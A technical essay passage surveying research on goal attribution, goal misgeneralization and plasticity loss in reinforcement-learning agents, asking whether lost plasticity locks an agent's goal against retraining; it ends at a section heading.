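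In one experiment, researchers had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move to a goal square on grids of different sizes. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activations. The reconstructed maps were coarse but usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map, so a wrong move can come from an inaccurate internal map of the grid.

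The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. With only four possible moves, some of those matches would occur by chance. The model's moves also fit the real grid better overall than they fit the reconstructed maps. When Arghal and colleagues changed the activations directly, the model's choices shifted only if they intervened in all layers at once. They describe the causal link as an open question.

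In their behavioral tests, they also placed a useless key on the grid. The model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves went toward the key. They conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An agent's choices can thus reflect both its current task and older associations, and the same could happen after retraining.

If a goal is what an agent's choices competently and consistently bring about, an agent can have one even if no separate part of its network represents it. Evidence from inside the network is still useful when behavior is ambiguous, especially for telling a changed goal from a changed belief, but it can't replace tests of what the agent chooses.

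### Why one environment fits many rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring an agent's goals from its behavior. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set always includes the reward function that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it.

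Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add a bonus to the reward for each step from state s to the next state s′:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a long run, the bonuses cancel. Each step's γΦ(s′) is offset by the next step's discounted −Φ(s), leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's total reward changes by this same amount, so the best policy under R is also the best under R′. The rewards differ, but the agent would make the same choices in every environment, so the difference doesn't matter for attributing a goal.

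A more troublesome ambiguity arises when two rewards lead to the same behavior in the observed environment but different behavior elsewhere. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) calls this experimental unidentifiability. For example, if every observed maze contains a single red cross, "go to red things" and "go to crosses" lead to the same behavior in those mazes.

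Watching for longer doesn't help, because an agent's reward can remain ambiguous even with unlimited data, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If an agent behaves optimally, the rewards in states it never visits can be almost anything, as long as they don't make it worthwhile to leave its path.

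They also proved that changing what actions do can be enough to remove the constraints. Suppose that pressing a lever always delivers food. The agent's behavior is then evidence about the value of pressing and getting food, but not of pressing and getting nothing, because that never happens. If the lever is later disconnected, rewards that explained the old behavior equally well can assign any value to pressing it. The proof covers rewards that can depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself.

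Observing the agent in more than one environment helps a great deal in determining its reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that two environments are typically enough to determine the reward up to an added constant, if they differ suitably in what actions do or in how much later rewards count. The result assumes that we know the agent's complete policy in both environments and that the agent chooses actions in a particular, partly random way. Amin and Singh similarly found that a small number of well-chosen environments can remove experimental unidentifiability. Arghal and colleagues point out that results like these need strong assumptions, such as optimal behavior, that are unlikely to hold for language model agents.

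Unchanged behavior is therefore weak evidence of an unchanged goal. In the red-cross mazes, further training could shift an agent's goal from red things to crosses without visibly changing its behavior. Behavior can also change while the goal stays the same. If someone removes a wall, for example, the agent should take the shortcut. To find out whether a goal persisted, one has to give the agent the same choices before and after retraining, using choices where the candidate goals would lead to different actions.

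### Capabilities and goals

An agent that fails such a test may have the wrong goal, or it may be unable to do what the test requires. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes capabilities, which correspond roughly to understanding how the environment works, from goals, which correspond roughly to the reward function the agent appears to optimize.

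Langosco and colleagues used the comparison between agents and devices to decide whether an agent that earns little reward in a new environment is still acting capably. They considered how a policy that had learned to reach a fixed goal square in a grid might behave once the goal or the starting position changed. One version reliably went to where the goal used to be, and its calculated probability of being an agent was 0.9999. Another had memorized a sequence of moves and acted randomly when it started somewhere else, and its probability was about 0.07. They note that the method quickly becomes impractical in large environments, and that it is hard to say beforehand how likely each possible goal is.

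A simpler experiment shows how a change of circumstances can expose a goal. They trained agents in mazes with keys and chests, where only opening a chest earned reward and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Collecting keys had been such a good strategy during training that it looked the same as wanting to open chests. (Their CoinRun agents had a similar ambiguity between a coin and the end of the level.)

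The distinction matters when retraining fails. If the maze agent now wanders and reaches nothing, it has lost a capability, and there is little reason to say it still has its old goal. If it goes to red efficiently from any starting point, the old goal is a good explanation. The case is even stronger if it also goes straight to the blue object when that is the only object in the maze, but picks red when both are there. The agent can then recognize and reach blue objects, so inability doesn't explain its choice.

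In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a model's capabilities can include things it does only after some tuning, and its goals are the capabilities it exhibits "without any tuning". On this definition, plasticity loss could reduce a model's capabilities, because tuning would bring out fewer of them. But we could infer nothing from plasticity loss about which goals the model has, since those are defined by what it does untuned. The definition also doesn't cover how easily training could replace those goals.

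### Habits and the devaluation test

Psychologists faced a similar problem with animals. A hungry rat that presses a lever for food looks as if it is pursuing the food, but it may just have learned to press whenever it sees the lever. The outcome devaluation test, which Adams and Dickinson developed, separates the two explanations. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe the classic design:

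1. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenters make the pellets unattractive. They let the rat eat its fill of them, or they give it an injection of lithium chloride after it eats, which causes nausea.
3. The rat returns to the lever, and the experimenters count how often it presses. Pressing no longer delivers any food.

The last step has no food because the rat could otherwise learn from pressing the lever that doing so now leads to something unpleasant. Without that feedback, the rat can only adjust by combining what it already knows about the lever, that pressing produces pellets, with its knowledge that it doesn't want pellets now.

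After moderate training, rats press less for the devalued food than for food they still want, but after extensive training they keep pressing for the devalued food. Researchers call this a habit, meaning that the surroundings trigger the pressing regardless of what the food is currently worth to the rat. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Adams discovered this effect of long training, and a long series of studies replicated it.

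A rat that has just eaten its fill might also press less because it is full. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* controls for this with two tests. Before one, the mice had 45 minutes to consume the flavor of liquid food they had earned by pressing a lever. Before the other, they had 45 minutes with a different flavor, and they consumed similar amounts. Mice with limited training pressed less after consuming the earned flavor than after the other, so fullness alone could not explain the drop.

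Long training does not always produce habits. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats trained for at least 100 sessions to press a lever for alcohol still pressed less if they drank alcohol beforehand, though individual animals varied.

Habits have been even harder to produce in people. Only one earlier experiment, with 31 participants, had found that three days of training made people less sensitive to devaluation than one day did. De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016, but longer training never produced stronger habits.

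In the first experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks. A white rectangle on the left of the screen meant that a shock to the left wrist would follow unless the student pressed the left pedal in time, and the right side worked the same way. One group practiced with each signal twice, and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the students that it would get no more shocks, and checked whether they still pressed the pedal on that side. Two of the other attempts repeated the earlier study, and the rest used loud noise instead of shocks or a task in which participants earned rewards.

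Later studies have had more success inducing habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that a game on participants' phones produced habits with longer training. The more engaged players were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they got more training and rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responding after about an hour, but the study had to exclude about half the participants in one experiment and 30 percent in another. Repetition can make behavior rigid, but it is far from settled how much repetition this takes and in whom.

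De Wit and colleagues stress that people may fail a devaluation test, and keep responding, either because a habit is strong or because their goal-directed control is weak, and that the usual tests don't separate the two. They think weak control may be the better explanation for people with compulsive disorders.

When applying the devaluation test to a neural network, researchers can freeze the weights to rule out new learning, but they also need a way to inform the agent that the outcome has lost its value. A simple policy network that sees only the maze cannot receive this information without more training, so it would fail the test even if it could find the red object from any position in any maze. A fairer test for such a network is to change the route, for example by blocking a corridor or moving the object. The agent passes if it reaches the red object by another path, and fails if it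 makes the same turns as before and ends up at a wall.

Rigid behavior can therefore be evidence that an agent lacks a goal. An agent with a stable goal has to change what it does when circumstances change, and one that can't may be following a routine. The more mechanically an agent repeats its old moves, the less its behavior supports the claim that it still has its old goal.

An agent that has lost all its plasticity could still find new routes to its old goal, though, so plasticity loss doesn't show that the agent has only habits. Plasticity concerns changes to the weights during training, and a network with frozen weights can still respond flexibly to what it observes. The AlphaGo network does this when it is given a board position that wasn't in its training.

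### Three strengths of lock-in

"The agent's goal is locked in" can mean that the goal survived the training it was given, that it would survive any training of a stated kind and budget, or that no training could change it. To write these down, let θ be the agent's weights, let T be a training procedure that turns them into new weights T(θ), and let G be the goal that well-chosen tests attribute to the agent. The three claims are:

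| Claim | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The goal survived the training given | G(T₀(θ)) = G(θ) for the one procedure T₀ that was used |
| It would survive any training of a stated kind and budget | G(T(θ)) = G(θ) for every T of that kind within that budget |
| No training could change it | G(T(θ)) = G(θ) for every T |

An experiment can show directly that an agent's goal survived a particular round of training. The training must reward the new goal in situations where pursuing the old one earns less, because otherwise it would not discourage the old goal. The agent must also reach the new object often enough during training to experience the reward. The experiment must then give the agent the same choices as before training, in mazes where the candidate goals lead to different behavior.

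It also helps to run the same training on a freshly initialized network. If that network doesn't learn to go to blue either, the training may have been too weak to teach any network that goal. Even with all these controls, the result doesn't show why the goal persisted. It might have persisted because the network had lost plasticity, or because the agent rarely explored.

Researchers need much more evidence to claim that a goal would survive any training of a stated kind and budget, such as 10 million steps of PPO with rewards for blue objects. They can't try every learning rate, set of mazes and random seed within those limits, so they have to search for the training most likely to change the goal. A single run that changes it refutes the claim, while repeated failures support the claim only as far as the search was thorough.

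A claim that a goal is fixed has to specify the training budget, because a network that learns slowly might keep its goal for 1 million steps and lose it after 20 million. For the same reason, a poor result on a target-fitting test is little evidence that a goal would survive a much larger budget than the test used.

Failed attempts to change a goal, however many, cannot establish that no training could change it. That would take a proof, based on how the network works and which updates are possible, that no possible update changes the agent's choices in the relevant situations. For an ordinary network that its developers can modify freely, the claim is false, because they could train a second network of the same shape to go to blue and copy its weights into the first. If this counts as replacing the agent instead of retraining it, the claim has to specify which changes count as training.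 It then covers only that kind of training, with no limit on the training budget.

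## What losing and restoring plasticity does to behavior

In several experiments, agents that lost plasticity also lost the behavior they already had. If plasticity loss fixed an agent's goal, these agents would have kept acting as before and only stopped improving. Other experiments gave a network new capacity to learn without changing any of the agent's choices.

### Policies that collapse

PPO collects a batch of experience and then makes several passes over it, adjusting the policy each time. To keep one batch from changing the policy too much, it tracks how much more or less likely each action has become:

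r = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

It then maximizes the average of

min{ r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A }

Here A estimates how much better the action turned out than the agent's average action in that state, and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Once a good action has become more likely by a factor of 1 + ε, clipping holds its term constant, so the term no longer changes the policy.

In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents on six Atari games and four MuJoCo tasks with simulated bodies. The feature rank of the policy network fell in five of the six games. They ran each body task with two activation functions, and the rank fell in seven of those eight settings. The networks also became worse at fitting arbitrary targets, and dramatically worse around the time the rank collapsed. Performance collapsed in three of the six games and three of the four body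 tasks. The collapse came earlier with more passes over each batch, but it also happened with fewer passes if training lasted long enough.

Moalla and colleagues use a small model to explain why clipping fails to prevent such a sudden decline. Clipping limits how far updates on a state can move the policy in that same state, but it doesn't limit their effect on other states. That effect is usually small if the states have different features. When nearly all units are dead, the features of different states become multiples of one another, so an update on one state moves the policy in all of them.

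Suppose only one feature is still active, with invented values of 1 in state x and 2 in state y. There are two actions, and the first is better in both states. The first action's probability is 1/(1 + e^(−dφ)), where φ is the feature and d is the difference between the two actions' head weights. At d = 0 the probability is 50 percent in both states, so with ε = 0.2 clipping should stop it at 60 percent. When the probability reaches 60 percent in state y, it is only 55 percent in state x. Updates on x then continue until x also reaches 60 percent, which raises y to 69 percent.

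In the experiments, the probability ratios strayed furthest below the clipping limit when the features were poorest. Moalla and colleagues also tried to prevent the collapse by penalizing changes in the inputs to the policy network's units from one batch to the next. With this penalty, the rank stayed higher, fewer units died, and the collapses no longer occurred in the games Phoenix and NameThisGame. This result is better evidence than a correlation that the features matter. But they claim a causal link mainly around the collapse itself, and their networks were fairly small and had no normalization layers.

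The behavior of the collapsed agents is easiest to see from the formula for the policy. For a choice among separate actions, such as the buttons in an Atari game, the head computes

π(a|s) = softmax(Wφ(s) + b)

where W holds the head's weights, b is a list of constants, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. If every feature is zero, Wφ(s) is zero as well, and only softmax(b) remains. The state has dropped out of the formula. In the collapse that Moalla and colleagues analyzed, the agent had the same near-uniform distribution over actions in every state, so it was pressing buttons almost at random. It could not recover either, because each new batch improved the policy less and less.

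An agent in this condition has no goal left to lock in. Its choices don't depend on the situation, so they don't competently bring anything about. A red-seeking maze agent that collapsed like this would be about as likely to step away from the red object as toward it. It would score close to zero for any goal on the measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which gives a randomly moving mouse a score of zero. The near-uniform policy may well persist under further training, but the old goal is gone. These networks had lost a great deal of plasticity without keeping their goals, so plasticity loss doesn't in general fix a goal in place.

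An agent's goals could more plausibly survive a milder loss of plasticity. The rank fell in five Atari games but performance collapsed in only three, so agents in at least two games avoided collapse despite a reduced rank. Any goals those agents had could have survived.

### Policies that become too narrow

Simulated walkers can also lose a skill while the task stays the same. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes an ant-like robot trained with PPO to move forward on a surface with constant friction. Its average performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot was failing in every episode. Most units in its network had become dormant, and the rank of the network's features had fallen sharply.

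Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, suggest a different route to such failures. When actions are continuous, like the forces at a robot's joints, a PPO policy usually outputs an average action μ(s) and draws the actual action from a normal distribution around it. The spread of this distribution, σ, often shrinks during training. The gradient of an action's log probability with respect to the average is

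(a − μ(s)) / σ²

Actions typically fall about σ away from the average, so the gradient grows roughly as 1/σ. Grieco and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, the gradient for the whole network grows at least this fast, and the curvature of the training objective grows at least as fast as 1/σ². Halving σ then at least doubles the gradient and quadruples the curvature, and a learning rate that was safe early in training becomes too large. They checked these growth rates by repeatedly resetting σ while training a simulated robot arm. The fitted exponents of 1/σ were slightly above 1 for the gradient and about 2 for the curvature.

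They then returned to the ant, in a version where the friction changes every 2 million steps. When they lowered the learning rate in proportion to σ², PPO no longer collapsed, but its reward stagnated slightly above 2,000, while other methods reached about 4,000. One of those methods also penalized large weights. Ordinary PPO did about as well when they made its σ change over training as it had under that method.

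Grieco and colleagues conclude that σ alone can explain why several remedies for plasticity loss work in this task. Their results also contradict part of the ranking by Dohare and colleagues. Dohare and colleagues' own remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps reinitializing the least-used units. With the random variation in actions switched off, agents trained with continual backpropagation scored about 20 percent lower than agents trained with the weight penalty alone.

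A very narrow policy is almost the opposite of a near-uniform one. The agent takes nearly the same action every time it meets a given state, but it can act differently in different states and may be quite competent. It is therefore a more plausible example of an agent stuck with its present behavior.

Grieco and colleagues tested this with the robot arm. They trained it to reach target positions, locked its first joint, and trained it for another 500 iterations. When they also reset σ to its initial value at the time of locking, the arm solved the altered task within 100 iterations. Without the reset it did much worse, even with extra encouragement to vary its actions. They then ran policies from iteration 100 on a real arm, using 50 target points. The average score was 0.045 with the reset and about −0.01 without it, but they tested only one policy for each method.

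Resetting σ doesn't change the network that computes the average action. It makes the agent try more varied actions and also makes the updates smaller, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two helped. The targets stayed the same after the joint was locked, so the result concerns relearning how to reach an old goal.

### Agents that barely move

Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found in *DrM* that agents learning to control simulated bodies from images often hardly move early in training, when many units in their policy networks are dormant. Over the first million frames of one example, the share of dormant units fell as an agent controlling a one-legged hopper progressed from lying still to crawling, standing and finally hopping. Its reward stayed low for much of this time, so the dormant share was a better indicator of progress than the reward.

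This agent had not yet learned to hop, so its immobility is no evidence that a skilled agent would stop moving if its units went dormant. The dormant share also fell during training here, whereas Sokar and colleagues saw it rise in DQN agents. The immobility could also be causing the measured dormancy, because an agent that lies still keeps seeing nearly the same image, and units that would respond to other images look dormant on that sample.

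Xu and colleagues found some evidence that reviving the network helps. Every 200,000 frames, their training method mixes the agent's weights with random ones, using a larger random share when more units are dormant. It also adjusts how much the agent explores. Without the weight mixing, success on three tasks with a robotic hand fell by close to 40 percent. But mixing in random weights also changes what the agent does, so the benefit may come partly from more varied behavior.

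### Forgetting old tasks while learning new ones more slowly

A network that becomes worse at learning can also forget what it has already learned. Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found both problems in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a Rainbow agent on a repeating sequence of Atari games, switching games every 20 million frames without ever resetting the network.

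The agent played reasonably well on its first visit to a game. Abbas and colleagues report that it retained nothing from earlier visits, so it had to relearn the game each time it came back. It learned more slowly than before and usually finished with a worse policy. In some games, it eventually stopped improving at all.

On the agent's tenth visit to the game Alien, its weights changed only 20 percent as much as on its first visit, although its prediction errors were still large. For an agent that had played only Alien for the same number of frames, the figure was 75 percent. In the first agent's final hidden layers, fewer than 1 percent of units still produced any output, so its large errors changed the weights little.

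The network probably lost both abilities because forgetting requires much less than learning. Learning a game takes updates that add up to a competent policy, while forgetting one only takes updates that disturb the weights the old policy relied on. The network still had plenty of capacity for such changes on the early visits, and by the late visits it had little competence left to lose.

Abbas and colleagues then replaced each ReLU with a pair, one responding to positive inputs and the other to negative inputs, so that one of the two is nearly always active. With its plasticity restored, the agent matched or beat its earlier performance each time it returned to a game, but it still forgot the game between visits. This is further evidence that plasticity loss and forgetting are separate.

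Plasticity loss was less severe when the tasks were similar. When the agent cycled through modes of a single game, it still clearly lost plasticity in Breakout. But in Freeway it recovered faster when it returned to a mode and exceeded its earlier scores, and in Space Invaders it did well in all modes but one. Each experiment took weeks, so the main comparison uses five runs, and Abbas and colleagues present it as showing that such failures can occur.

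Dohare and colleagues ran much larger experiments but did not design them to measure forgetting. In one, a network learned thousands of image problems in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart. It reached up to 88 percent accuracy on early problems, but by the 2,000th it did about as well as a network with no hidden layers, or worse. After each problem, they tested the network only on that problem, and they reset its head before the next. In another experiment, they kept training the network on the old classes as they added new ones, to keep forgetting out of the results. These experiments are strong evidence that new learning can fail, but they don't show whether old behavior would have survived.

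Whether plasticity loss fixes an agent's goal depends partly on when the loss happens. A network that suddenly lost its plasticity before any new training began might keep its old policy. In the experiments by Abbas and colleagues, networks lost plasticity gradually, and training on other games destroyed their old policies as they lost it. An agent retrained for a new goal could similarly lose the old goal before it had properly learned the new one.

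### Adding plasticity without changing the policy

A direct way to separate plasticity from behavior is to change one and hold the other constant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* introduced a procedure for this in 2023. Its authors freeze the network's current head, h_θ, and create a new head with random weights in two identical copies. Training can change one copy, θ₁′, while the other, θ₂′, stays frozen. The agent's action ratings become

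h_θ(x) + h_θ₁′(x) − h_θ₂′(x)

where x stands for the features that the earlier layers compute. At the moment of injection, θ₁′ = θ₂′, so the last two terms cancel and only h_θ(x) remains.

The agent from the earlier example rates going left at 3, going right at 1 and waiting at −2. If the new head gives these actions 0.4, −0.3 and 0.2, the rating for going left is 3 + 0.4 − 0.4, which is still 3, and the other two ratings don't change either. The ratings stay the same for any input, including states the agent has never seen.

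From then on, the trainable copy learns a correction to the old ratings, and the earlier layers keep learning too. If those layers didn't change, the trainable copy would have to raise its output for waiting from 0.2 to above 5.2 before the agent preferred waiting to going left. The old ratings are still part of the sum, but new learning can outweigh them. The number of trainable weights is unchanged, so a gain in learning can't come from having more of them.

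*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* tested the procedure on 57 Atari games, using Double DQN, a variant of DQN. Each agent played for 200 million frames, with an injection after 25, 50 or 100 million. The paper discusses four games in detail:

| Game | Without injection | With injection | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Scores stopped improving | Final scores doubled | Severe plasticity loss, from about 25 million frames |
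| Space Invaders | Scores rose more and more slowly | Faster improvement late in training | Plasticity loss that began to matter at about 100 million frames |
| Assault | Scores stuck at about 2,800 | No gain | A failure to explore |
| Robotank | Steady learning | No gain | No sign of plasticity loss |

In Assault, enemies appear only above the player's ship until the score reaches about 2,800, after which they also come from the sides. By then the agent had learned that shooting left or right was useless, and it didn't start doing so when it became necessary. Adding plasticity with a fresh head did not change this behavior or raise the score, as one would expect if the agent hardly ever tried shooting sideways.

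Across all 57 games, plasticity injection brought consistent improvement in 12, minor improvement in 18, a negligible effect in 24 and a negative effect in 3. The researchers sorted the games by looking at the learning curves, with three runs per game. Adding a new head also clears the optimizer's running averages, so they tested whether that explained the gains. Copying the old averages to the new head made little difference, so the gains probably came from the new weights. They describe restored plasticity as their best interpretation of the gains, because plasticity itself is hard to measure.

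Later results were less favorable. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents trained with methods such as PPO, which learn only from experience gathered with the current policy. Several remedies developed for other settings failed, and some did worse than no remedy. According to *PRIME*, plasticity injection was among the remedies that did not work with PPO in their study. Methods they call "regenerative" did help consistently.

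*Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) found that injecting a new last layer after 25, 50 and 75 percent of training had little effect. This was also ineffective in MuJoCo tasks with another algorithm, TD3.

Researchers have also applied plasticity injection to different parts of an agent's networks. *FIRE* (2026) applied it to the whole value network in agents trained with the algorithm SAC. SAC uses a separate network to choose actions, so the agent's behavior at the moment of injection would stay the same even if the added outputs did not cancel out. *Stagnant Neuron* applies the idea to single units in the networks of agents that work in teams. It splits a unit into three parallel branches whose combined output equals the old one, so that the unit can learn again without losing what it has learned.

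A complete reset is a cruder way to restore plasticity because it also erases the policy. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, agents whose networks were all reinitialized every 200,000 steps did better on the two harder of three tasks, and their advantage grew as the observations became noisier. But if an agent returns to its old goal after a reset, it has relearned that goal from stored experience and the reward, so resets can't be used to compare agents that behave the same but differ in plasticity.

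### Recycling dormant units

ReDo, which Sokar and colleagues proposed in 2023 to revive dormant units, changes far less of the network. At regular intervals during training, it computes every unit's dormancy score on a sample of states. If a unit's score is at or below the threshold τ, ReDo gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero.

Both changes are necessary. The new incoming weights will probably make the unit respond to some states again, and the zero outgoing weights keep its new activity from affecting later layers at first. The next updates can change the outgoing weights because their gradient depends on the unit's activity, which is no longer zero. Once the outgoing weights are nonzero, the incoming weights start to receive a gradient too.

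How closely this preserves the agent's outputs depends on the threshold τ. If τ is zero, the method recycles only units that were inactive on every sampled state, so removing their old connections doesn't change the outputs on those states. With a small positive τ, the outputs change slightly. Sokar and colleagues used 0.1 in most of their experiments because it performed better than 0 or 0.025.

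Even with τ at zero, the guarantee covers only the sampled states, as *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes. Suppose a maze agent has recently seen only red objects, and one of its units responds only to blue ones. ReDo would classify this unit as dormant and cut its outgoing connections. The agent would behave as before in its current mazes but might behave differently when it next saw a blue object. Since an agent's goal includes its choices in new situations, ReDo could alter the goal without any visible effect during training. Plasticity injection avoids this problem because its new terms cancel on every input.

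Sokar and colleagues tested ReDo on 17 Atari games. DQN normally deteriorates when it makes many more updates per step of experience, but with ReDo it benefited from the extra updates. Widening the network up to fourfold helped less than using ReDo at the original width. Performance collapsed when they instead recycled randomly chosen units or the most active ones. The agent's behavior evidently depended on its active units, so replacing dormant ones did little harm.

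More recent tests suggest that ReDo's benefits depend on the network and the task. Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that it failed to restore learning in a newer network with normalization layers and connections that skip layers, because low activation no longer identified the units that had stopped learning. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) tested ReDo at three thresholds on five simulated humanoid tasks, and agents scored about the same with it as without it.

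### The same policy with different plasticity

Plasticity injection produces two agents that behave identically. Call the original weights θ and the weights after injection θ⁺. At the moment of injection,

π_θ(a|s) = π_θ⁺(a|s) for every state s and action a

so any test of what the agents choose must attribute the same goal to both, and G(θ) = G(θ⁺). Yet they can differ in plasticity. In Phoenix, the original agent had stopped improving, while the one with the new head went on to double its score. Reversing the head's weights showed earlier that agents with the same plasticity measurements can behave differently. Injection adds the converse, that agents with the same behavior can differ in their ability to learn.

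The evidence that the agents differed in plasticity is indirect, since it comes from their later performance. *AltNet* (2025) notes that the cause of plasticity loss is still unknown, which makes it hard to determine directly whether a system has lost plasticity. Plasticity injection failed in other settings, but a single pair of agents with the same policy and different plasticity is enough to show that a policy doesn't determine how well its network can learn.

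Someone who believes that plasticity loss locks in goals can accept all of this. Lock-in concerns what happens under future training, and two agents can share a goal today even if only one of them could acquire a different goal tomorrow. If T is training that rewards a new goal, it is entirely possible that

G(T(θ)) = G(θ) but G(T(θ⁺)) ≠ G(θ⁺)

In that case the original agent would be stuck with its goal under this training, and the injected agent would not.

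This reply is correct. The injection results distinguish having a goal from being unable to change it, and they do not refute lock-in. They also imply that nobody can detect lock-in by watching an agent whose weights are frozen, however many situations the test includes, because θ and θ⁺ would get the same result on every such test.

The Atari experiments also show that restoring plasticity doesn't correct a goal by itself. A red-seeking agent still seeks red immediately after an injection. If training then continues with the old reward, the agent may just get better at reaching red things, much as the Phoenix agent got better at Phoenix. The experiments never changed a game's reward, so they don't show whether the extra plasticity would have made a new goal easier to teach. A later section uses injection to test that.

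## Changing the goal while the features stay

Swapping two head weights redirects the two-feature maze agent, but that agent is a made-up example with exactly the features the swap needs. Real networks differ in how easily their goals can be changed without changing their features. Researchers have designed some agents to keep goals and features separate, and have looked for a similar separation in networks trained in the ordinary way.

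### Successor features

A value estimate mixes two kinds of knowledge: what an action leads to, and how much reward those outcomes earn. If the reward changes, an agent that has stored only values has to relearn them all. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, keep the two kinds of knowledge apart. They write the reward for a single step as a weighted sum of features:

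r = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + … = φ · w

The features φ describe what happens in that step, such as whether the agent touches a red object or a blue one. The weights w give the reward for each. Since the weights are the same at every step, they can come out of the sum over future rewards:

Q^π(s, a) = E[Σ γ^t (φ_t · w)] = E[Σ γ^t φ_t] · w = ψ^π(s, a) · w

The list ψ^π(s, a) holds the expected discounted total of each feature if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows policy π. Barreto and colleagues call these totals successor features. They describe the consequences of acting, and the weights alone determine which consequences count as good.

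Suppose that going left leads to totals of 3 for red and 1 for blue, and going right leads to totals of 1 and 4. The agent picks the action with the higher value:

| Weights (red, blue) | Value of left | Value of right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | Left |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 4 | Right |
| (1, 0.6) | 3.6 | 3.4 | Left |
| (1, 0.7) | 3.7 | 3.8 | Right |

The features and their totals are the same in every row. The choice flips once blue is worth more than two thirds as much as red, so changing it doesn't require a full swap of the weights.

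To find the new weights, the agent records the features and the reward for a sample of steps, then picks the weights that minimize the average of (r − φ · w)². In this example it has to estimate only two numbers, and the network that computes the totals doesn't have to learn anything. Barreto and colleagues compare the weights to an animal's changing taste for food and water as it becomes hungry or thirsty.

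### Why new weights are not always enough

The totals are specific to one policy. Suppose a corridor leads up to a junction with a red object on one side and a blue one on the other. The old policy always turns toward red, so the blue total for going up is zero. With weights (0, 1), the agent would turn toward blue if someone placed it at the junction, but it has no reason to enter the corridor. The review *Predictive representations* (2024) notes more generally that new weights alone only re-evaluate a policy the agent already knows.

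Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017), in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, found this problem in a grid world. Keeping the learned totals helped a lot when they moved the goal one cell at a time. They then moved it from corner to corner, which changes the best policy much more. With the share of random actions fixed at 30 percent, the agent learned the first reward and the first policy and kept both through every later change. It ran out of time on the other goals, but solved the task easily when a goal like the first one returned.

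This agent's model was linear, with a separate entry for every state and action. It had no hidden units that could go dormant, and it could represent every goal exactly. Lehnert and colleagues suggest that the optimizer, starting from the old totals, could not adjust to the new reward. When they raised exploration to a high level after each change and then let it fall, the agent did adapt. It needed 34.5 steps per episode on average, compared with 99.5 for a standard method that learns values directly.

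Barreto and colleagues avoid part of the problem by storing totals for several policies. In each state, the agent evaluates every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value it finds:

a = argmax_a max_i ψ^{π_i}(s, a) · w

If one of the stored policies seeks blue, the corridor has a positive blue total under that policy, so the agent goes up. Barreto and colleagues prove that an agent acting this way does at least as well as each of its stored policies, apart from errors in the estimated values.

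The method was tested in a four-room environment with three classes of objects, whose rewards changed every 20,000 steps over 250 tasks. An agent using it earned more than twice as much reward as one that reused old policies in another way, and that second agent earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. In another test, a simulated arm practiced reaching 4 of 12 targets and also got better at reaching the other 8.

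They also prove a limit on how much reward the agent can lose compared with the best policy for the new weights:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max · min_j ‖w − w_j‖ + ε)

Here w_j are the weights of the goals the agent has already learned, φ_max is the largest size of the feature list at any step, and ε is the error in the agent's value estimates. The guarantee is useful only when the new goal is close to an old one. If γ is 0.9, φ_max is 1 and ε is zero, then moving from weights (1, 0) to (0, 1) gives a limit of about 28. No policy could earn more than 10 in total, so the formula guarantees nothing for a complete change of goal. The agent may still do well, as it did in the experiments.

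The features must also be able to express the new reward. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) gives the example of a reward that peaks when a feature is near some preferred value. If the feature is the distance to a red object, a single weight can reward being closer or farther away, but it can't reward staying exactly five squares away. Regression would then find the best available weights, and the agent would pursue an approximation of the intended goal.

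*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the formula to cover such cases. It separates the possible loss into parts due to the distance from the learned goals, the misfit between the reward and the features, and errors in the learned totals. Plasticity loss would most directly affect the errors in the totals, because the network has to learn them.

### Agents that take the goal as an input

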